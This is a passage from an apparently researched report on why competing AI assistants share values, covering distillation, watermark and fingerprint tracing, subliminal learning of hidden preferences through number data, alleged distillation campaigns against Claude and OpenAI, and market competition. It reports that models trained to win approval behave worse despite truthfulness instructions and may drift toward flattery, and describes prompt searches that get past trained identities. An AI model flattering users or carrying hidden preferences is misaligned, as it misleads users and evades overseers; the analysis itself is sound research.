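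*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) provides a better test of style, using a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The researchers had two watermarked teachers, OLMoE and a DeepSeek model, each continue 40,000 snippets of web text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each teacher's text and looked for the watermark in Llama's own writing. They detected it in 79% of the texts when OLMoE was the teacher and 81% when DeepSeek was, compared with just over 1% when the teacher had no watermark. Subtle wording habits can therefore pass from one model family to another.

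Values may not pass from teacher to student as easily as a watermark does. The watermark is in all the text the student trains on, but a view on euthanasia appears only in text that touches on the subject. Refusals may not pass on as easily either, because a developer who doesn't want them can delete them from the dataset before training.

### Asking a model who it is

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure how much existing models had learned from others. In one test, they asked models about their identity, using an automated search for wordings that would get past the identity each model had been trained to give. They counted how often a model claimed to be a different one, such as Claude or GPT. In the other test, they used the 1-to-5 similarity rating to compare models' answers on general tasks, mathematics and user requests with those of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

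| Model | False identity, base version | False identity, tuned version | Similarity to GPT-4o, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% | 3.63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% | 4.14 |
| Qwen-Max | no result | 25% | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no result | 25% | 4.10 |

GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers about their identity most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Claude (3.74) and Doubao (3.72) also scored low on similarity. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, barely above Qwen-Max.

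The two tests gave conflicting results for some models, though. The tuned Qwen2.5 72B never misnamed itself, yet its answers were among the closest to GPT-4o's. Llama sometimes misnamed itself but had the least similar answers of the models tested.

A false name is weak evidence of distillation. A base model has no name and may imitate one of the many web pages that contain conversations with ChatGPT. Later training teaches the assistant its name, so a low score may only mean that the developer did this thoroughly. The score also depends on the prompts. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 25% to 7% on a stricter count that excluded prompts containing identity-related words. At most, a false name suggests that the training data included some of the other model's text, which could have come from a web crawl or a deliberate campaign.

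The similarity test has the opposite weakness, because factors other than distillation can also raise the score. Models may answer alike because they trained on the same web text or because their raters had similar tastes, and good answers to mathematics problems should resemble each other anyway. Lee and colleagues call a high score a high degree of distillation, so they assume the cause they set out to measure.

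### Tracing a teacher

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reviews several newer methods that look for a particular teacher's traces in a student's writing. PoS Templates, from 2025, uses grammatical patterns to assign each of a student's answers to one of several candidate teachers. It has no built-in option for "none of these", so it would name a teacher even for a model that never had one. DistillDetect, from 2026, checks which candidate's text is more probable under the student than under an earlier version of the student, so outsiders can use it only if they have that earlier version. The paper's own method, SCOUT, needs only current text from the student and the candidates, and is designed to work even after the student has had further training.

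*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a test on seven models whose developers had openly trained them on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The method correctly picked R1 from ten candidate teachers every time. All seven models had the same teacher, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would recognize others. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers hid R1's written reasoning and left only its final answers. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so the method would probably struggle to identify them as teachers.

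Developers can also mark a model's answers so that they can later detect whether another model was trained on them. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in for the unknown student to work out which word choices would leave the most detectable trace after fine-tuning, then favour those words in the teacher's answers. The trace was detectable in mathematics, conversation and code, with little loss of quality. But a developer cannot add a fingerprint to answers a rival has already collected.

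### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

A preference can also pass to a student model through data that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

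Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely failed when teacher and student started from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and that the teacher's preference comes from a small change Δ to them. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce that difference changes the student's parameters by

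δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the outputs are only numbers. This result depends on both models having the same J. Separately trained base models have different ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a step that matches the teacher's numbers to also transfer its love of cats.

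Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on its rank. Before training, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard system prompt that had been present during training. At rank 512, the rate was only 10.3%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and Llama 3.1 never showed it.

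Developers that train their own base models therefore have little reason to worry that training on numbers or code from a rival's model will pass on its moral values unnoticed. Such transfer could matter more for the many smaller assistants that companies build on the same open Qwen base, or for successive models from one developer. It is unlikely to explain shared values among GPT, Claude and Gemini.

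Ordinary distillation can pass on a teacher's values through the text itself, without a hidden channel. A student trained on thousands of answers that put honesty before loyalty can learn to do the same, whatever its base model. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune several base models on one teacher's advice and compare their verdicts on new dilemmas with the teacher's. They could train a second group of students only on the teacher's code, to see whether students also pick up the teacher's values from text on an unrelated subject.

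### Allegations of covert distillation

The best-known disputes concern Chinese developers and American models. A 2024 survey, *Large Language Models*, notes that OpenAI forbids customers from using its service to create competing models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Neither company objects to distillation itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones.

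In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model would have taken in any machine-written text on the web, which could include the output of OpenAI's models.

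The allegations grew much larger in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude. Anthropic (2026) published further counts in September, but they cover different lengths of time and so can't be used to rank the companies.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
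|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Some of the alleged training data came from ordinary customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers give people in China cheap access to Claude and sell logs of their conversations to model developers. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such logs.

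Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers to its customers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, some people who switched from Claude to Kimi to get a different answer were still using Claude. Researchers who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could also have received Claude's answers, though nothing suggests that this affected any particular study.

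OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on September 30. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found 15,000 suspicious users by late July and attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution. Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail, including network addresses, request data and coordinated timing, but outsiders can't check it. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse.

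The US government has sided with them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also dates this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was public.

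US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several AI experts found the claim unsupported and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable's release on July 1. But Fable had also been briefly available in June, and July 1 was when access resumed after a US export ban. Fifteen days is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough for some late fine-tuning. China's commerce ministry later rejected the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese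 models.

### What the campaigns could copy

Most of the alleged campaigns sought to copy abilities, especially coding, reasoning and using software tools. These transcripts contain little moral or political advice. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from it, which suggests that a student model can learn a teacher's skills without learning its refusals. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distilled models as dangerous, but the claim is plausible if the harvested conversations contain few refusals.

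A developer can use a rival's model to teach its own model behaviour that the rival did not intend. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. A model trained this way would learn partly from Claude's text but still differ from Claude on Chinese politics, where earlier tests found the clearest divide between developers.

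Using a rival's model as a judge may be more likely to copy its values. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used it to judge answers. If Claude supplies the reward, its preferences, including any for cautious or balanced answers, replace those of human raters. The effect would depend on what Claude graded, since grading a program reveals less about values than choosing between two replies to a grieving parent.

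Even if all the allegations are true, copying would explain only part of the similarity between rivals. The three leading models that gave such similar moral verdicts came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none of the allegations is that one of these companies copied another.

### Model collapse

Concern about training on machine-written text began with declining quality rather than similarity between models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits.

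*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) later found that models did not collapse when each round's synthetic text was added to the original text instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level if the data accumulate. Developers generally keep their human-written text, so a complete collapse is unlikely.

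These experiments follow one line of models, each learning from the last, and a loss of variety within one line does not make separate lines more alike. Take the earlier example of a model that divides its metaphors for time between a river, a thief and a weaver, with a collision probability of C₀ = 0.38. If each new version copies the shares found in n answers from the previous one, the expected collision probability after t versions is

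C_t = 1 − (1 − C₀)(1 − 1/n)^t

When each version of a model trains on 100 answers from the previous one, the average chance that two of its answers match rises from 38% to about 62% after 50 versions, because random fluctuations gradually eliminate metaphors. If two developers do this separately from the same starting point, one model may drift towards the river metaphor and the other towards the thief, so the average chance that their answers match stays at 38%. But if both developers train on the same 100 answers each time, their models drift together, and the chance of a match also rises to about 62%. Recursive training therefore makes competing models more alike only when they learn from a common pool. The web is such a pool, and chatbot answers make up a growing share of it.

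## Whether competition produces different values

In most markets, a company can win customers by offering something its rivals don't. If every leading assistant gives secular advice, a developer whose assistant drew on faith should attract the many people who prefer such answers. But in some markets, rivals offer similar products. Whether competing assistants should be expected to differ depends on how people pay for them, what people use them for and what the developers have in common.

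### Two sellers on a line

In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling set out the best-known argument that competitors crowd together. In the simplest version, customers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. Two sellers offer the same product at the same fixed price, and each customer buys from the nearer one. The line can also represent tastes, such as a range from the most traditional advice to the most secular, with distance as the gap between the advice a person wants and the advice on offer.

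Suppose the sellers start at 0.25 and 0.75. Each serves half the customers, who are on average 0.125 from their nearest seller. If the first seller moves to 0.65, the halfway point between the two shifts to 0.70, so that seller now serves 70% of customers. The second seller can reply by moving to just below 0.65, and the two keep moving until both are at 0.5. Each then has half the customers again, but the average distance has doubled to 0.25.

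Hotelling also let the sellers choose their prices, and d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that his conclusion does not follow in that case. When two sellers are close together, a slightly lower price can take the whole market, so neither has a price worth keeping. d'Aspremont and colleagues then assumed that the cost of distance rises with its square, which gives stable prices wherever the sellers are. If the first seller is a distance a from the left end and the second is b from the right end, the first charges

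p = c(1 − a − b)(1 + (a − b)/3)

where c sets how much customers mind distance. With a seller at each end, both charge c and serve half the market, so each earns 0.50c. If the first seller moves in to 0.25, its share rises to about 54%, but its price falls to 0.81c and its earnings to 0.44c. Both sellers therefore stay at the ends. Customers now have two very different products to choose from, but the average distance is 0.25, the same as when both sellers were in the middle.

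The fixed-price version is closer to the market for general-purpose assistants, because many people use them for free and a rival cannot win those people with a lower price. A developer that earns money from advertising also wants as many users as it can get. But the incentive to move to the centre is weaker because there are more than two developers. Three sellers at 0.5 would each serve a third of the customers, but one that moved slightly to the side would serve nearly half.

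Differences in values also affect competition only if people choose assistants for their values. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) reports that people usually pick Gemini because it works well with Google's other services, and that Claude has become a convenient tool for work. If most people choose for reasons like these, whether an assistant's moral outlook differs from its competitors' has little effect on how many users it attracts or keeps.

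The models' measured positions do not fit Hotelling's account well either. Almost all of them were on the secular and self-expressive side in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, whereas a pull towards the middle of the public would have put them near the balanced answers. Developers may be aiming at the middle of a narrower group, such as paying customers, or the shared lean may come from training and have little to do with competition.

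### Sensible choices with a worse result

Rivals can also become alike because each makes a sensible choice without regard to the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with a model in which two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

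In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates ranked in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. In this example, φ is 1.5 for the evaluators and 1.57 for the algorithm, and the candidates are worth 100, 0 and −100 to a firm after wages. The table shows a firm's average gain.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
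|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17.4 | 14.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gains 14.5, compared with 15.2 if neither had adopted it. When the firms share a ranking, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. When they use separate evaluators, the second firm sometimes hires a good candidate whom the first misjudged.

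The losses in such examples are usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate that, with three firms and four candidates, the average gain per firm is about 0.551 with a shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss is about 4% in another case, and sharing an algorithm makes no difference under a different standard model of ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

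Something similar could happen to advice. Each person gains by consulting the best assistant, but if everyone does, second opinions become less useful. Someone who asks a friend about a job offer learns little if the friend's view came from the same assistant. However, in the hiring model, each candidate has a true worth, so a second opinion can correct the first. A second opinion on whether to put family before career is instead useful because it may raise a consideration that the first left out.

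### When it pays to differ

People who use AI to compete have a reason to avoid getting the same answers. For example, a slogan works less well for two advertisers if they both use it. Raghavan (2024) studies this incentive in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, with a model in which producers use AI to choose what to make.

In the simplest example, two producers choose between content worth 3 and content worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same kind. Each would always pick the first kind if there were no rival. Let p be the probability that a producer picks the first kind. In equilibrium both kinds must pay equally well on average:

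3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2)

This gives p = 0.8. The two producers would create the most value together at p = 0.6, because they would duplicate each other less often. Their average total is 3 if both always pick the first kind, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 at best. Raghavan proves that variety in this model increases with more competitors but never exceeds the best amount. The total value in equilibrium is always at least half the best possible total.

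To test the theory, Raghavan had six small open models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, such as "salmon" or "snapper" for a fish beginning with S. In the main version, players who gave the same answer split the point. The simulated players could adjust only the temperature. The results are averages over 25 combinations of letter and category.

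With a single player, Llama 3.1 did best, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. With enough players, Phi did better than Llama. When players could also choose between these two models, a single player would pick Llama, but in larger groups a clear majority picked Phi. At high temperatures, Llama's answers became more varied mainly because more of them were wrong, while Phi gave many different correct answers. A benchmark that scores one answer at a time would not have shown Phi's advantage.

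The result shows that a developer can gain from offering something different, even if its model scores lower on a standard test. But this incentive depends on users being worse off when they get the same answers as each other. A person deciding whether to move a parent into a care home is no worse off if a stranger gets the same advice. Developers therefore have more reason to make their models differ in the slogans and product names they suggest than in their moral priorities.

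When people do worse by making the same choice as others, they may choose differently even if they all use the same tool. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent each compound, so the companies would not all pursue the top-ranked one.

Models may respond less well than people to incentives to give different answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes models' default similarity from similarity that depends on incentives. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer found that models remained about as similar as before in games that rewarded different answers, while people diverged. If users let their assistants decide, competition may produce less variety than Raghavan's model predicts.

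### People whom every system fails

Average losses can be small even when a few people do very badly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people who get a bad result from every system they deal with, such as applicants whom every employer rejects. They measured the problem as

H = (share of people whom all the systems fail) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

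If three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will wrongly reject the same 0.8% of applicants. If all three actually wrongly reject the same 4%, H is 5, because 4% is five times 0.8%.

Bommasani and colleagues suspected that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. They trained models for different tasks on loan and census records, using either the same people's records or separate samples from the same population. Sharing the records generally raised H, which measures how much the models' failures overlap, although their error rates barely changed. In the census data, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages would have missed much of it.

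Building systems on the same large pretrained model, as many developers now do, does not always make them fail in the same ways. In tests on photographs of celebrities, systems built on one shared model overlapped less in their failures than systems trained from scratch. In tests on text, the overlap depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model to each task.

For assistants, the nearest equivalent to a job rejection is a refusal. If three assistants each refuse 5% of requests for help with fiction, and their refusals are unrelated, a writer will almost never be refused by all three. But if all three object to the same violent scenes, some writers will get no help from any of them. The argument that a fixed number of applicants must go without a job doesn't apply, because an assistant can help one writer without turning another away. The measured moral differences between developers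 are somewhat reassuring, since Grok carried out requests that other models refused.

### Biases that cancel out

Competition might serve users even if no developer shares their values. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults assistants made by drug companies. Each assistant is biased towards its maker's drug, but the average of the companies' interests matches the doctor's own. The paper shows that a user who consults several biased assistants can do as well as with a single assistant that shares the user's goals, if some mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's.

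*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) extends the idea to many users who want different things. If providers can treat each user differently, a similar condition guarantees that every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, competition can fail completely. A provider may then withhold useful information from all users because it dislikes what some would do with it.

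Collina and colleagues checked their conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of models approximated most groups' preferences well, and adding providers improved the fit, but some groups remained harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger under the stricter condition, which they need for guarantees when everyone gets the same assistant.

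A bias shared by every developer would undermine this argument, because competition can cancel only biases that differ. Suppose a person's preferred balance between tradition and autonomy is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three assistants are at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. No mixture of the three reaches 0.3, and adding a fourth at 0.75 does not help. Many people in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues likewise had preferences outside the range of all the models.

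Competition may even give competing models the same fault. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers, votes or attention on social media, and found that this could make them behave worse despite instructions to stay truthful. Developers who compete for users' approval could likewise all end up with assistants that flatter.

### How concentrated use is

Estimates of ChatGPT's lead in 2026 differ widely. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users but was losing ground to Gemini. Monavista Daily cites figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini, 10.3% for Claude and less than 5% for each other service. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received 61.35 billion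 of the 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September.

Sensor Tower's shares match each service's number of users divided by the total for all services, so someone who uses ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts once for each. Graphite's estimate counts visits, so the same person counts almost entirely toward ChatGPT.

One divided by the sum of the assistants' squared shares gives the number of equally popular assistants that would make the market equally concentrated. That number is about 3.3 using Sensor Tower's figures and about 1.5 using Graphite's. Graphite's is probably the better guide to whose advice people read. A rival with different values adds little to the variety of advice in society if people rarely use it.

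Software developers, who can switch models more easily, spread their use more widely. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. By the same kind of calculation, the effective number of companies whose models were in use rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026.

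### What developers share

Public leaderboards give developers a common target. On LM Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers who train for these votes are all training for the same voters' tastes. Raman and colleagues show in theory that even developers with very different strengths can end up with almost identical skill profiles, because the same ranking rewards them all.

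In practice, their data on 422 models from 59 organizations show that competitors moved closer to the leader but still had different strengths. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Yet their relative strengths were hardly more alike than if the researchers had shuffled the scores between developers. Google's and Meta's models, for example, were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding. These categories measure skill rather than values, and two models could win the same number of votes for advice because they give the same advice.

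Developers also share suppliers. Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and rate answers, has worked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes it more likely that the three developers' preference tuning rewards the same kinds of answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, but this matters less because the hardware does not shape a model's values. A cloud company could influence values only by using its commercial power, for instance by refusing to host certain kinds of model.

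Laws and public opinion also push competing models toward similar answers. Developers that sell in the same countries face the same laws on defamation, privacy and consumer protection, and sometimes the same government rules on political content. Offensive answers can also make headlines, while few people notice bland ones. In July 2025, xAI had to apologize after Grok posted praise of Hitler. Suppose a bold answer pleases 30 users in 100 and offends 10, but each offended user costs the developer four times as much as a pleased one brings in. The answer then loses money even though three times as many people liked it as disliked it, so every developer has the same reason to avoid it.

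### Where developers differ on purpose

Some developers nevertheless advertise their models' values. In its published constitution for Claude, quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic writes that Claude's honesty should be "substantially higher" than ordinary human standards. The Decoder's article compares ethical stances in the AI market to product features, with Claude as the conscientious model, Grok as the obedient one and GPT as the pragmatic choice. xAI has promoted Grok as an alternative to what it sees as the political bias of other models.

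Companies' published principles don't always imply that their models behave differently. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both set out whose instructions come first when the company, a business customer and a user disagree, and both discourage the model from pushing its own opinion on divisive political questions. The documents are most useful for helping users identify which differences are intentional. For instance, Claude is unusually reluctant to deceive people, which matches what Anthropic says it wants.

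Chinese and European developers add some variety, but mostly on particular subjects, such as Chinese politics. Models with open weights could add more, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain them. Llama and Hermes, which share a base model, had almost unrelated preferences after separate tuning. An organization can therefore offer different values without building a base model from scratch. A church or a trade union could in principle tune its own assistant, though it would still have to persuade people to use it instead of a more convenient one.

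### Customization and defaults

If users can change an assistant's values through instructions, they may not need a choice of developers. Models often follow such instructions well, as the tests with stated values and political positions showed. The Decoder reports that telling models to put duties first made them much more sceptical of arguments that appeal to good outcomes, while the opposite instruction had a weaker effect. So some changes of outlook may be easier to make than others.

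Ready-made personalities are a simpler option. OpenAI added several to ChatGPT in August 2025, including Cynic and Nerd. These mainly change the assistant's tone and can leave its recommendations the same.

Customization affects society less than it affects the individuals who use it, because most people keep the default settings in software. If nine in ten users of an assistant keep the default, two random users will both have it 81% of the time. If only half keep it, a quarter of pairs will still share it. People are also unlikely to ask for a view of a problem that they have never encountered. Someone who has only seen secular advice, for example, may not think to ask for religious advice.

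An assistant that adapts perfectly to each user also differs from a market that offers several outlooks. In the model by Collina and colleagues, users do well when they get what they already want. Someone who hopes an adviser will challenge their priorities needs an assistant that does not simply adopt those priorities.

### Counting independent suppliers

The number of developers says little about choice if their models mostly agree. A simple correction uses the formula that earlier reduced 30 correlated estimates to fewer than two independent ones. For m suppliers whose answers have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

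m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five suppliers with an average correlation of 0.6 amount to 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Suppliers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

When the correlation is 0.6, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many companies enter the market. One supplier with a different outlook would raise that number more than a dozen similar suppliers would. The six models in the Swedish election study had an average correlation of about 0.77 in their political positions, so by this measure they count as about 1.2 independent models.

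The formula comes from averaging estimates of a true value, where independent errors cancel. People usually choose one assistant rather than average the values of several, and an average correlation can hide how much choice they have. If four of five models are identical and the fifth is unrelated to them, six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0. The average is again 0.6 and the effective number is about 1.5, but a user can choose between two distinct outlooks. A user would not have that choice if all five models differed slightly from each other in similar ways.

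The result also depends on the choice of questions, as it did for moral dilemmas, and it ignores how strong the models' positions are. An effective number of 1.2 is hard to interpret without the same figure for a comparable group of people.

For values, a more useful measure would be the share of people who accept the priorities of at least one assistant. Researchers could show people unlabelled advice from every major assistant on the same contested questions and count those who reject all of it. A new developer would raise this share only by satisfying people who had rejected the advice of every existing assistant.
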